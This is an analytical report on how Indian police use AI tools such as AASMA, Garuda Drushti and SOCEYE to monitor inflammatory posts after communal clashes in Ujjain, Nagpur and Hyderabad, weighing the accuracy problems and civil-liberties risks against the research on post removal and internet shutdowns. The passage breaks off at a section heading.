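# Government AI Monitoring of Inflammatory Posts After Communal Violence in India and Other Multilingual Democracies

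## How governments watch social media after communal violence

In South Asian usage, communal violence is violence between religious, ethnic or caste communities. While it is still going on, people film it, argue about it and spread rumours about it on Facebook, Instagram, X and WhatsApp. Police forces and ministries in several multilingual democracies now monitor those platforms for posts that might start or prolong a riot. Software does much of this work by collecting and sorting posts and flagging some for an officer, who may then ask the platform to take a post down or look for the person behind it. Indian agencies have had such tools since about 2013.

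Supporters of AI monitoring value its speed, because a rumour can bring a crowd onto the street within hours. Critics worry about what else the software can read and how little people outside the agencies know about its use.

### The Ujjain clashes of September 2026

Ujjain, a temple city in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, will host the Simhastha, a huge Hindu pilgrimage fair, in 2028. The city is widening a road beside the Shahi Masjid, an old mosque, to prepare for the fair. The district administration wanted to remove a part of the mosque about nine feet by four, according to *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026). Opponents gathered at the site overnight, The New Indian Express reported in *Madhya Pradesh* (2026). On the morning of Monday 28 September, people in the crowd threw stones, and police fired tear gas and charged at the crowd with canes. Six officers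 were injured.

The police blame social media for the size and mood of that crowd. *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026), in the Hindi daily Nai Dunia, describes the posts they cite. On 27 September one man used Instagram to ask as many people as possible to come to Chhatri Chowk, a city square. A video on another account called people to the mosque at two in the morning. On Monday a third man filmed himself saying that the police had arrived with an excavator and that everyone should hurry to the Shahi Masjid. Two more accounts carried reels that the police say were fabricated with AI. Some of the messages claimed that the administration was razing the entire mosque, according to Jagran (2026), another Hindi daily, and some compared the work to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, the Ayodhya mosque that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992.

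According to the police, these posts spread first and the crowd then pushed through the barricades. That order is consistent with the posts having drawn the crowd, but it doesn't prove they did. The demolition was real, people had been gathering against it since Sunday night, and a crowd might well have formed without any reel. The rumour was false in that the administration had agreed with the mosque committee to remove only one part. But a minaret fell and the roof was damaged during the work, according to Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026).

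Investigators in Ujjain began examining online posts, CCTV and drone footage on the day of the clash, Outlook India reported in *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026). By the next morning police had arrested 15 people, five of them influencers, according to Amar Ujala's *उज्जैन* (2026). By 1 October, Nai Dunia reported, police had opened eight cases against 34 people, arrested 24, and got Instagram and Facebook to block more than 100 accounts and pages. They were also searching the phones and call records of those arrested to learn whom they had contacted before and after the clash.

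### Communal, inflammatory, inciting

Officials responding to communal violence often use *communal*, *inflammatory* and *incitement* interchangeably, though the terms differ in meaning. *Communal* means concerning hostility between religious, ethnic or caste communities. *Inflammatory content* means posts, images or videos that somebody judges likely to provoke hatred or violence between communities. *Incitement* is a narrower term for speech that urges violence or another unlawful act, or is likely to cause one, and the law may punish it.

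A post announcing that the mosque committee had agreed to the removal would be about a communal issue but would, if anything, calm people. In June 2025, a video of someone throwing a slipper at the same mosque during a Hindu procession spread and outraged Ujjain's Muslims, according to Free Press Journal's *Slippers Thrown At Ujjain Masjid During Jagannath Rath Yatra*. The video showed an insult and was inflammatory, but it did not urge anyone to do anything, and it was also evidence against the thrower.

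The excavator video is harder to classify. Its literal message is a call to come to a mosque, and whether that amounts to incitement depends on what its maker could foresee when a crowd was already facing a police line. A clip of the state president of AIMIM, a Muslim-led party, is also hard to classify. Police had detained him on the day of the clash, and Nai Dunia reported that in the video he spoke of a contest coming soon in which everyone would have to settle accounts. Some listeners will take that as a threat and others as ordinary political talk.

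Police also act on posts that do not fit neatly into any of these categories. In Ujjain, they arrested a man over a reel that described the 2025 Pahalgam attack, in which gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, as a conspiracy by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Free Press Journal's *Madhya Pradesh* called the reel provocative and reported that Hindu organisations had lodged the complaint, though the reel's accusation was against a politician. In nearby Indore, police opened a case in March 2026 against five accounts that had passed off a fight in Mumbai as a scene from a pop concert, according to Free Press Journal's *MP News* (2026). The false claim had no communal content.

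For the Ujjain posts, police used sections 196(1), 299 and 353(2) of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, which cover promoting enmity between groups, outraging religious feelings and spreading false reports that create enmity. None of these offences requires a call to violence, so police can prosecute a good deal of inflammatory content that is not incitement. This gives them a reason to want software that searches for such content as well as incitement.

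### From a post to an arrest

To collect posts, an officer first gives the software something to look for, such as a keyword, hashtag, place or list of accounts. A Delhi university built one such tool, the Advanced Application for Social Media Analytics (AASMA), for Indian agencies. It can search by location, time and language, according to Ranjini K (2020), in *Advanced Application for Social Media Analytics (AASMA)*. The news site Scroll.in reviewed official documents about AASMA in 2018 and found that it could gather live data round the clock from Twitter, Facebook, YouTube, Flickr and Google+. The state-owned defence manufacturer Bharat Electronics (BEL) advertises a similar platform for continuous monitoring.

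Whose posts a monitoring tool collects depends on what it searches for. A keyword search collects posts from everyone who uses the word, including reporters and people objecting to it. A location search includes bystanders, and a search of listed accounts collects whatever those people post, even if it is unrelated to the violence. These tools work on public posts and can't read encrypted WhatsApp groups, though police can read a group's messages on a phone they have seized.

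The next step is to classify the posts. The simplest method is to check them against a list of slurs. A trained model is more flexible. Engineers give it thousands of posts that people have labelled, and it sorts new posts by their resemblance to those. AASMA sorts posts into positive and negative, according to a note by the National Police Mission, a central police-reform body, that Scroll.in quoted. This is a crude way to detect communal hatred, because a furious complaint about a broken road counts as negative, and a cheerful post celebrating an attack on a shop may well count as positive.

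Classification still leaves more posts than anyone can read, so the software ranks them by risk, typically by how fast a post is spreading, how many people follow its author and where it comes from. HuffPost India's *The Indian Government Has Been Spying On Your Social Media In Secret* (2018) described how AASMA identifies "top users" and alerts officers by email and SMS based on criteria they set themselves, which lets them decide what counts as a risk. The police note listed "sensitive issues and protests" among the tool's uses.

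A flag only marks a post or account as needing attention. An officer should then read the post, check that the footage shows what the caption claims and decide whether any law applies. In Ujjain, police were going through viral videos to establish who had made the inflammatory material and which accounts had shared it. Nai Dunia's account of that work mentions no automated sorting, so Ujjain illustrates the later stages of the process better than the earlier ones. Other Indian forces have automated more of the process. Nagpur's police launched a tool in May 2025 to track, analyse and respond to posts in real time, according to The Hitavada's *Takes flight Nagpur Police bolster social media monitoring* (2025).

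After reviewing a post, the authorities can have it removed or have the account blocked. In India they mainly use Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government order blocking, or Section 79(3)(b), for which the Home Ministry runs a portal called Sahyog. Nai Dunia does not name the provision used for the Ujjain blocks. Police can also arrest the author or issue a prohibition order that applies to a whole city.

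Sometimes officials shut down the internet instead of monitoring and removing posts. DW reported that they suspended internet services in Sambhal, Uttar Pradesh, after clashes in November 2024 over a court-ordered survey of a mosque. Removing selected posts is milder than a shutdown, which silences everyone, and this is probably the best argument police have for monitoring.

### The Bhopal order

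Three weeks before the Ujjain clashes, Sanjay Kumar, police commissioner of Bhopal, the state capital, issued an order prohibiting inflammatory posts. He used Section 163 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, the code of criminal procedure, which allows urgent preventive orders. The order bans anyone in the city from circulating messages that inflame religious, social or caste-based sentiments, or spreading rumours that could lead to violence, according to *Bhopal Police chief issues strict order against inflammatory social media content* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. It also bans liking, commenting on, sharing or forwarding such posts, and makes administrators of online groups personally responsible for what circulates in them. Cyber cafés must photograph visitors and keep a handwritten register of every customer with proof of identity.

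Kumar's reason for making the order so broad was that comments and replies often stir up more hostility than the original post. He issued it on 7 September without hearing from anyone affected, on the ground that there was no time to notify them all. The section permits this in an emergency. The order ran for two months, and disobeying it was an offence.

The ban on liking lets monitoring identify many more possible offenders, because a post has one author but may have thousands of likes. A like is also very weak evidence of what a person meant. The ban on commenting is even odder because, as IANS describes it, there is no exception for someone who comments to say that a video is fake. Holding group administrators responsible extends enforcement to private groups, which software can't reach, by making one member police the rest.

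In mid-November, soon after the two months ended, Kumar used the same section again. He required police permission for every protest, march, public meeting and effigy-burning in Bhopal, and barred speeches against the sentiments of any community, according to The Hitavada's *City under watch* (2026). He said police need notice to arrange security and manage traffic. The opposition Congress party objected, according to IANS's *Bhopal Police makes prior permission compulsory for protests, rallies* (2026). It had planned a march for 26 November over alleged vote theft.

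### How the software goes wrong

A police force might use software to search for posts that call for an attack on a place of worship. Some of the posts the software flags will be such calls. Others will be false positives (posts flagged in error), such as a news report quoting the call, a resident warning her neighbours, or a bad joke. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category. *Recall* is the share of all posts in the category that the software finds.

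An officer who widens the search to catch more calls for violence will also flag more innocent posts, and narrowing it to avoid those false alarms will miss some real calls. Because hardly any of a city's posts on a given day call for an attack, even software that rarely misjudges an innocent post may flag more innocent posts than real calls.

Police can roughly estimate precision by counting the flags that reviewers reject. Recall is much harder to measure in the field because nobody sees the posts that the software missed, so researchers estimate it on test collections that people have labelled. A reviewer can dismiss a false positive in a minute, but a false positive that gets past review can lead to a person losing an account or spending a night in custody.

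### Many languages, several scripts

India's constitution lists 22 languages, and people write them online in their own scripts, in Roman letters, or mixed with English in one sentence (code-mixing). The Quint's *Can Tech and Humans Work Together* collected examples from posts about communal clashes, including deliberate misspellings such as "Muzlims" and "j!hadists", which keyword searches miss. Searches that expect Devanagari script also miss Hindi words typed in Roman letters, such as *shantidoot* ("messenger of peace"), which some users apply sarcastically to Muslims. Tarunima Prabhakar of Tattle, a collective that builds tools against misinformation, told The Quint that software can match approximate spellings from a list of slurs, but that users keep inventing new ones.

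Posts are hard to classify because many of the words are harmless in themselves. "Abdul" is a common name and "peacefuls" looks like praise, but both are used to sneer at Muslims. "Ola" and "Uber", two taxi apps, are used in place of "Allahu Akbar". People have to label examples to teach a model the difference, and they disagree. Researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, wrote guidelines based on English posts and then gave them to six annotators in each language. English speakers used some swear words casually, but the Hindi annotators thought the Hindi translations should not be left online.

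These faults also affect ranking. If a model scores Hindi posts more harshly than Bangla ones, Hindi posts will rise to the top of the officer's list regardless of the real danger. The reviewing officer must read the language and know current local slang. The Ujjain posts were mostly reels, which are harder to search because software must first turn the speech into text. HuffPost India reported in 2018 that AASMA supported Hindi, Bangla and other Indian languages, but did not say how well.

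### AASMA and the Social Media Communication Hub

The Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, a Delhi state university, developed AASMA around 2013–14 with money from the central IT ministry. Scroll.in found in the institute's annual report that more than 40 central and state departments had deployed it by April 2017 and that another 75 had asked for it. The report did not name the departments. The government classed the project as "strategic", and the ministry offered it to police for free. A later reply to a right-to-information request said it was installed at 61 locations and being installed at 59 more, according to Business Standard's *From New Delhi to Patna govt is watching your social media*.

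Neither the ministry nor the institute answered Scroll.in's questions about who used the tool or who supervised it. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that mass collection is surveillance even when the posts are public, and that it needs authorisation, oversight and a remedy for people it harms. Prakash Singh, a former police chief of Uttar Pradesh and Assam, said officers can already get authority to intercept a particular suspect's messages, and he saw no reason for them to gauge everyone else's feelings.

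The Social Media Communication Hub was more ambitious and far more visible, though preventing riots was not its main purpose. In April 2018 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting published a tender for software and at least 20 staff to monitor Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn, internet forums and email. Bloomberg's *Centre Wants "Mass Surveillance Tool", Overreach Possible, Warn Analysts* (2018) described a system that would follow individual accounts, archive conversations, predict the effect of headlines and give online discussion "a positive slant for India".

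Mahua Moitra, an opposition legislator, challenged the plan in the Supreme Court. At a hearing on 13 July, the judges said it would be "like creating a surveillance state". LiveLaw's *Plan To Set Up Hub For Monitoring Social Media Dropped* (2018) reported that the Attorney General told them on 3 August that the government was withdrawing the tender, and that the bench closed the case because nothing remained to decide. Firstpost's *Attorney General informs Supreme Court of Centre's decision to withdraw its proposal* reported that he also promised a complete review of the government's social media policy. The court therefore never ruled on whether the state may monitor public posts in bulk. The public learned of the Hub only because the ministry had to advertise for a supplier. Agencies could get AASMA by asking for it, without a tender, and its installation continued.

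## The Nagpur riot of 2025 and the monitoring tool launched after it

AASMA and the abandoned Hub were central government projects, but some city police forces have since acquired their own tools. Police in Nagpur, in the state of Maharashtra, launched theirs, Garuda Drushti, ten weeks after a riot on 17 March 2025. The chief minister said it was the city's first riot since 1992.

### The burnt cloth

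*How Nagpur's violence reflects India's deepening divide* (Rahman, 2025) reported that a Bollywood film about Aurangzeb had revived anger against the Mughal emperor, who had a Hindu king executed in the 17th century. Hindu nationalist groups wanted his tomb demolished, though it is more than 400 kilometres from Nagpur. Two of them, the Vishva Hindu Parishad (VHP) and the Bajrang Dal, protested at about 11.30 that morning in Mahal, a neighbourhood where both Hindus and Muslims live. They burned an effigy of Aurangzeb wrapped in green cloth.

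Muslims who saw it said that the cloth was a *chadar*, which worshippers lay on a saint's tomb, and that it carried verses from the Quran. A delegation complained to the police. Police registered a case against the protesters at 3.09 pm, according to ThePrint's *How VHP, Bajrang Dal protests over Aurangzeb's tomb spiralled into a night*. By then the story was spreading on social media. Violence broke out at about 7.30 pm and continued for four hours across several neighbourhoods. It injured 33 police officers and five civilians, and one person later died.

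Devendra Fadnavis, Maharashtra's chief minister and home minister, called the story a rumour. He told the state assembly that officials had enlarged the video and found no verses on the cloth. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found a clearer video on a local news outlet's Facebook page and showed it to three people who could read the script. They identified the cloth as a chadar and the text as Quranic verses. Alt News also found a similar cloth on sale online, and it confirmed that the video showed the Nagpur protest by matching the protesters' shoes to those in a news agency photograph. Meanwhile, police had first denied the burning and then confirmed it, but declined to say what was on the cloth.

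Unlike the rumour in Ujjain, which exaggerated what the administration was doing, the central claim in Nagpur appears to have been true, but it was still inflammatory. Software that looks for posts likely to anger a religious community would flag an accurate report of the burning as readily as an invented one. Officers also treated such reports as offences when they opened a case against two journalists who had posted videos of the protest, accusing them of inciting violence between communities.

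### What police did online

Maharashtra Cyber, the state's cybercrime agency, had identified more than 140 posts and videos by 19 March, two days after the riot. According to News Arena's *Cyber cell flags over 140 posts inciting Nagpur riots* (2025), the agency sent platforms notices under Section 79(3)(b) to have the material removed. It also served notices under Section 94 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita to learn who ran the accounts.

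The city's cyber police did their own search and identified 97 posts with false information (Fartode, 2025, *Facebook post on Nagpur riot traced to Bangladesh*). Several claimed that two of the injured had died in hospital, which was untrue at the time. Police also found threats from both sides and opened four cases. One Facebook user had promised a larger riot. Police traced the account to a man living in Bangladesh and asked Facebook to block it.

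Many of the 97 posts were soon reported to have come from Bangladeshi IP addresses (Raghunatha, 2025, *Bangladeshi link emerge in Nagpur violence*), and Fadnavis said that some were in the kind of Bengali spoken in Bangladesh. This is thin evidence of a foreign plot, because an IP address shows only where a connection appears to come from, and people abroad comment on Indian riots for many reasons. Fadnavis said on 22 March that it was too early to speak of a foreign link (The Hitavada, *Cost of damage in Nagpur violence will be recovered from rioters*).

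According to Scroll's *Nagpur violence* (2025), he also announced that day that officials had identified 68 inflammatory posts and had them deleted. He said people who had incited violence online would become co-accused in the riot cases. It isn't clear how the 68 posts relate to the 140 or the 97. If they were part of the 140, fewer than half of those had been deleted after five days.

Nearly all of this came after the violence, which Fadnavis saw as the failing. He said that messages had asked people to gather, and that police would have known what was being planned if they had monitored social media properly that afternoon. Free Press Journal's *Better Social Media Tracking Could Have Helped Prevent Nagpur Violence* (2025) reports that he thought the police were able to do this but were not in the habit of it. He still denied that there had been an intelligence failure, and a day later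 he argued that the gap between the protest and the violence had been too short to prepare.

The gap was eight hours, and police learned of the grievance without software, because the delegation told them in person. A Congress politician, Prafulla Gudadhe, said that the complainants had brought video evidence and that police took a long time to register the offence. Nagpur's police commissioner, Ravinder Kumar Singal, replied that he had met the delegation and promised action. Monitoring could have alerted police to the call to assemble. That would have been useful, because a public message giving a place and a time is easier to recognise than hatred, and police can respond by sending officers without removing any posts.

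### How Garuda Drushti works

Three local developers, Shreyas Kawale, Akhilesh Wadsamudrakar and Saish Daware, first showed the tool at a hackathon run by the city police. It then went through a two-month pilot with 10 to 15 review meetings, according to Nagpur Today's *Nagpur Police Launch 'Garud Drishti' to Monitor Social Media* (2025). Singal launched it on 27 May, so the pilot must have begun by late March, and the developers had probably started work before the riot.

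Officers search by keyword, hashtag or image. Image search matters because many inflammatory posts are pictures or screenshots without captions, which a keyword search would miss. The Hitavada reported at the launch that the software sorts the results into classes, including "religious sentiments", "political activities" and threats to VIPs, and produces a daily intelligence report. Officers can report a post through the platform's ordinary complaint channel or, if they judge it unlawful, send a notice under Section 79. A platform that does not act on the notice risks losing its safe harbour.

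The class names describe subjects, not offences, so religious sentiment could include a festival greeting and political activity could include a rally announcement. The outcome then depends on the officer who reads the report. A daily digest of a city's political activity is also useful to a government for purposes unrelated to riots.

The tool also has facial recognition, which can search publicly shared images for a face from CCTV or the internet and link it to online accounts. The cyber laboratory that opened alongside it has equipment for extracting data from phones and mapping a person's contacts and movements from call records. An officer could start with a face in riot footage, find the person's account, and then identify the people they had called. The same search would work on a bystander, and a false match would put an unrelated person under investigation.

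### Why a search took a day

At its launch the tool collected posts with four bots, programs that visit social media pages and copy what they find. A search covering 5 kilometres took about 24 hours, and one covering 1 kilometre took one or two hours. This is roughly the difference to expect if posts are spread evenly, because a circle with five times the radius has 25 times the area. Searching a shorter period also saves time.

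If a 5-kilometre search had begun at the moment of the protest on 17 March, it would have finished at about 11.30 the next morning, twelve hours after the violence ended. A 1-kilometre search around the protest site could have finished by early afternoon on the 17th. It might have found the calls to gather if the people posting them were nearby and the tool could locate them, but many posts carry no location.

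The developers planned to expand to about 2,000 bots, which they expected to cut a 5-kilometre search to about an hour. Four bots working for 24 hours do 96 bot-hours of work, which 2,000 bots sharing it perfectly would finish in about three minutes. The one-hour forecast makes sense if the police wanted to run around 20 searches at once, and The Hitavada mentioned simultaneous searches as a goal. Platforms could also slow the searches, since they tend to throttle or block programs that request too many pages. The June and August announcements don't include the number of bots, so it is uncertain whether the police ever reached 2,000.

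### 30,000 accounts or 30,000 posts

Fartode (2025) reports in *Garuda Drushti* that the police had reviewed 30,108 accounts and flagged 643 objectionable posts by 12 June. On 10 August Fadnavis gave a different version, saying that the tool had examined 30,000 posts and that 650 offensive ones had been identified and removed from the platforms (The Week, *Maharashtra has access to world's best tech to curb cyber crime*).

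The August figures look like the June figures rounded. If they are, accounts were wrongly reported as posts, flagged posts were wrongly reported as removed posts, and two further months of work were not counted.

The rate of objectionable posts depends on which version is right. If the tool examined 30,000 posts, it found about one in 46 objectionable. That is high for ordinary traffic and would suggest that officers had already narrowed the search to likely offenders. If it examined 30,000 accounts with, say, 50 posts each, the rate is about one in 2,300.

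Neither announcement included an error rate or even a count of the flags that officers rejected. The number of removals can't replace that count, because platforms have a reason to comply with a police notice even if the post is lawful. Officers could also have checked for missed posts by reading a random sample of those the tool didn't flag. Without such checks, the 643 flags don't show how accurate the tool was.

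### From hate speech to job adverts

Police presented the tool in May as a way to counter misinformation, hate speech and threats. By August Fadnavis was describing it as a system for preventing fraud on social media and promising to widen its scope and capacity, according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra CM Fadnavis Launches 'Garuda Drishti' to Detect Fraudulent Activities* (2025). Later that month the police upgraded it to combat human trafficking. The upgraded tool scans Facebook, Instagram and other platforms for fake job offers, escort services and fraudulent advertisements, and officials said it would let them register cases faster, according to Nagpur Today's *Nagpur Police Launches AI-Powered Tools Under Operation Shakti to Combat Human Trafficking* (2025). Police also installed separate facial-recognition cameras around the city to find missing women and children and track repeat offenders.

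Trafficking is a serious crime, and few people would object to police looking for fake job offers. The extension also took little work, since a tool that collects public posts in bulk needs little more than new search terms and a new class. But an escort advert doesn't show that anyone has been trafficked, so the error rate for this use needs to be measured separately, just as it did for the original use.

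### Did the tool prevent unrest?

Fadnavis said in August that police had used the tool effectively to prevent tension and law-and-order problems caused by rumours and hateful posts. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt Launches 'Garuda Drishti' To Combat Cybercrime And Online Hate* lists the same claim among the tool's achievements. Neither account gives an example of a rumour the tool caught or a crowd it kept from forming.

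The calm after the launch is weak evidence that the tool prevented riots. Fadnavis said Nagpur had no riots between 1992 and March 2025. At a rate of one riot in 33 years, the chance of another in the ten and a half weeks between the launch and his speech would be under one per cent. Tension after March may have raised the risk, but the city would still most likely have stayed quiet without the tool.

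To make a convincing case for the tool, the police would need to publish an example showing a post, when the tool flagged it, when officers acted, and signs that people were already responding to it. They could provide stronger evidence by comparing Nagpur over several years with similar cities that lacked the tool. Until someone does that, the best evidence comes from research on other places and other measures.

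### Research on removing posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) fines large platforms that fail to remove hateful posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that posts became less hateful after the law. They also found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell more in places with greater exposure to far-right social media, by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure. In an earlier draft (2023), they estimated a 4% fall in the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees by comparing the changes before and after the law in more and less exposed groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

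This is good evidence that removing posts can reduce violence, though the effect is small. It comes from a national law that bound the platforms for months and years, and the crimes were scattered attacks, whereas Nagpur's police were trying to stop a crowd within hours. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), two of the economists, Müller and Schwarz, favour clear, narrow rules based on existing law and warn that removing posts may distort online debate. The Bhopal ban on liking a post is far from what they recommend.

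Research on India gives less support to removing posts. Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025), in *Online speech and communal conflict*, compared 22.4 million posts from Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists, with records of attacks on religious minorities from 2020 to 2022. Hindu-chauvinist hashtags were associated with more attacks on Muslims and Christians, and hashtags about overcoming religious divisions with fewer. Both associations disappeared when the internet went down for unrelated reasons, which suggests that the online speech had some effect.

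These posts were not overtly aggressive and made no factual claims, so they counted as neither hate speech nor misinformation. Schutte and colleagues concluded that censorship and fact-checking can miss some harmful speech. A tool like Garuda Drushti would either miss such posts or, with a wider search, flag huge amounts of ordinary religious and political expression. Their result on conciliatory hashtags suggests that false positives could also make matters worse by taking down appeals for calm.

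### Research on cutting internet access

Indian states still shut down the internet for the same purpose. In April 2026, authorities in north-eastern Assam reportedly suspended mobile internet in two districts after violence, citing the risk of inflammatory content on WhatsApp, Facebook and other platforms, according to the Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that tracks outages.

The effect of internet shutdowns is hard to measure because officials order them where they already expect trouble. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, found that Indian shutdowns were associated with increases in violent collective action far more than with peaceful protest, which could mean that shutdowns cause riots or that riots cause shutdowns. Politics also complicates the comparison, as Miner (2025) found in *Strategic disruptions* that Indian shutdowns occur mostly where the ruling party has less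 support.

Other data seem to support shutdowns. Michael Collyer and Joss Wright analysed daily records from 2016 to 2019 and found that the number of riots fell by 0.08 with each additional day of a shutdown across India, though not in Jammu and Kashmir. *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (Global Information and Technology Controls Hub, 2022), which summarises the work, warns of confounding factors. An obvious one is that riots also die down without shutdowns.

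Officials order shutdowns by district, but some places inside a blacked-out district still pick up a signal from long-range towers across the district border. *Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary paper whose figures may change, compares these places with neighbouring ones that lost their connection, counting riots in the week before and the week after each shutdown. Before the shutdowns, the two groups had similar numbers of riots. Afterwards, riots fell by about 0.46 per subdistrict where the signal survived but by only about 0.21 where it did not, so the blackout led to roughly 0.25 more riots per subdistrict than there would otherwise have been. It had no detectable effect on the number of protests.

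This would explain why officials believe in shutdowns. They impose one near the peak of the unrest, see the riots subside, and credit the shutdown with a decline that would have been steeper without it. The estimate is not very precise, and it is only weakly significant under one of the stricter statistical tests. Long-range towers stand mainly in rural areas, so the finding may not hold in the middle of a city like Nagpur.

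Schiller suspects that people still turn out when the internet is off but are less organised, which makes violence more likely. Evidence from Myanmar partly fits this. *Technology of Liberation or Control* reports that reduced internet access after the military coup cut demonstrations but not other kinds of political conflict. The Koo study is also compatible, because it shows that an outage breaks the link between hashtags and attacks, not that it makes attacks rarer overall. A blackout may stop a hateful hashtag from spreading, but it may also stop a mosque committee or a police commissioner from telling a crowd that a rumour is false.

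## Permanent AI monitoring systems in Hyderabad and Karnataka

Nagpur's police launched their tool after a riot. Telangana and Karnataka, two neighbouring states in southern India, want software that monitors social media every day, whether or not there has been unrest. Karnataka's Cabinet approved a statewide system in February 2026, and police in Hyderabad, Telangana's capital, launched a system called SOCEYE on 18 May. The Congress party governs both Telangana and Karnataka but is in opposition in Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh, so support for these tools isn't confined to one party.

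### Two clashes in Hyderabad

Hyderabad's police tried out SOCEYE on posts about two communal clashes. One began at about 11.30 pm on 14 January 2026 at Puranapul, in the old city, when someone entered a temple's veranda and damaged a banner and a plaster idol. A crowd of about 300 then attacked a nearby Muslim shrine, vandalised graves, set fire to a two-wheeler and threw stones at police, according to South First's *11 arrested in Hyderabad communal violence which injured several* (2026). At least ten people were injured, four of them police officers.

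Police ruled out a conspiracy at that stage. Telangana Today's *Hyderabad* (2026) reported that, according to police, people came from nearby when they heard of the damage, and the crowd grew as messages circulated on social media. One rumour claimed that the attacker had destroyed the temple's main idol. A deputy commissioner denied it and said the attacker had never entered the inner temple. As in Ujjain, the rumour exaggerated a real event.

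Some of the posts about Puranapul would be hard for anyone to classify. South First reproduced one that described an organised campaign to desecrate Hindu temples and accused the Congress government of protecting its vote bank. N Ramchander Rao, state president of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, said much the same at the site, according to ThePrint's *Old Hyderabad tense after Puranapul temple vandalism sparks mob clash with police*. The claim could inflame people, but it was also an opposition party's public criticism of the state government.

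The other clash took place at Gudimalkapur late on 16 May, two days before the launch. Cow vigilantes, Hindu activists who stop vehicles they suspect of carrying cattle, surrounded a truck parked near a shop. The driver, Rasul Sheikh, correctly told them that he was carrying plywood. In Alt News's *Hyderabad cow vigilantes raid truck, find plywood instead of cattle*, he says police arrived about 20 minutes later and told him to drive to the police station, but more men blocked the road on the way and stoned the truck. The broken windscreen injured him, his brother and an officer riding with them.

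Local residents fought back against the vigilantes, and police used canes to disperse the crowd. On 18 May, the day SOCEYE launched, police opened an attempted murder case against five of the vigilantes, according to The Siasat Daily's *Attempt to murder case filed against gau rakshaks after Gudimalkapur violence*.

### How SOCEYE works

SOCEYE stands for Social Media Observation and Cyber Intelligence. Its dashboard combines calls to Dial-100, the police emergency number, with internal intelligence alerts and information about events in the city, according to The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad police launches AI tool ‘SOCEYE’ to tackle harmful online content*. Officers see these next to what the software collects from social media. An officer could therefore look for posts about a fight outside a temple after someone phones to report it, or check a post urging people to gather in a square against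 emergency calls from the same area.

Officers can use the software to search public profiles by keyword. They can also set up a list of keywords for a particular protest or religious procession and follow related posts as they appear, Security Today's *Hyderabad Police launch AI-powered social media surveillance platform ‘SOCEYE’* reported. The software continuously monitors accounts that police have marked for communal or disruptive content and sends automatic alerts about them.

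An AI model then rates posts as high, medium or low risk according to their "nature and sensitivity". Police haven't published the criteria. Sensitivity is a doubtful measure of danger, because an accurate report that a mob had smashed Muslim graves would be among the most sensitive posts in the city that night. Reviewers who start with the high-risk posts might therefore find many written by journalists.

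SOCEYE also looks for accounts that repeatedly share or amplify sensitive content. Police say this replaces hours of manual work, and it could be useful if a few accounts were driving a rumour. But share counts don't show why someone shared a post, so a fact-checker who reposts false videos to debunk them, or an activist who documents hate speech, would look like a prolific spreader until an officer read the captions.

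Officers who decide that a post is harmful can use SOCEYE to ask the platform to act, and the system records each request. Those records could be the most useful part of SOCEYE for holding the police to account. An auditor could use them to work out how many requests platforms refused, how often police asked for the removal of news reports, and how many hours passed between a post and a request. Hyderabad's police have released no such figures.

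SOCEYE covered many subjects from the start, whereas Nagpur's police added fraud and trafficking to their tool after its launch. SOCEYE monitors posts about drugs and women's safety, flags stalking, bullying and child sexual abuse material, and sorts the complaints that residents send to police accounts. Some of these uses are much easier to defend than the search for communal posts, whose lawfulness often depends on context. Images of child abuse, for example, are illegal whoever posts them.

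### The pilot

Police said that SOCEYE identified 85 "hateful and communally sensitive" posts about Puranapul and 126 posts about Gudimalkapur during the pilot. V.C. Sajjanar, then Hyderabad's police commissioner, called this an exceptional success and said that prompt steps to have content removed had kept the peace, according to Telangana Today's *Hyderabad Police launch AI tool SOCEYE to track online trouble mongers* (2026).

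The figures count only what the tool found. Police did not say how many posts the tool had examined, how many of its flags officers had rejected, how many posts platforms had removed, or which languages it could read. Hyderabad's residents post in Telugu, Urdu, Hindi and English, often mixing them and often using Roman letters. "Communally sensitive" is broader than "hateful", so the 85 may include posts that broke no law.

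The claim about keeping the peace is weak for both incidents. South First found no further violence at Puranapul by 20 January, six days after the clash. On 1 April an official said the police's new monitoring platform was still two to three weeks from use. Unless police had a working prototype in January, the software must have found the 85 posts long after the violence ended. The software could have worked in real time at Gudimalkapur, but police had already dispersed the crowd with canes.

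The next day, 17 May, the Telangana police's Central Analysis Team sent X a notice about 16 accounts that had published videos and photographs of the Gudimalkapur clash, including those of the news outlets The Siasat Daily and NewsMeter. The team wrote that the content appeared to target particular communities and might lead to mobs, according to The News Minute's *Telangana police move against 16 X handles over Hyderabad communal clash posts*. Activists replied that some of the accounts had been drawing attention to the attack on the driver. One activist, SQ Masood, said police were ignoring the hate that right-wing groups spread on Instagram.

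Police haven't said whether SOCEYE supplied the 16 names. Either way, the notice shows how broadly officers in the same state read "inflammatory" on the day before the launch. They cited Section 69A, though only the central government can order blocking under it, and Section 79(3), under which a platform can lose its safe harbour. They also cited Section 94 of the criminal procedure code, which police use to demand records. Yet they asked X to review the posts under its own policies. A platform could read that as a request or a legal threat, and one that wants to avoid trouble has an incentive to treat it as a threat.

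### SOCEYE and Blura Saga

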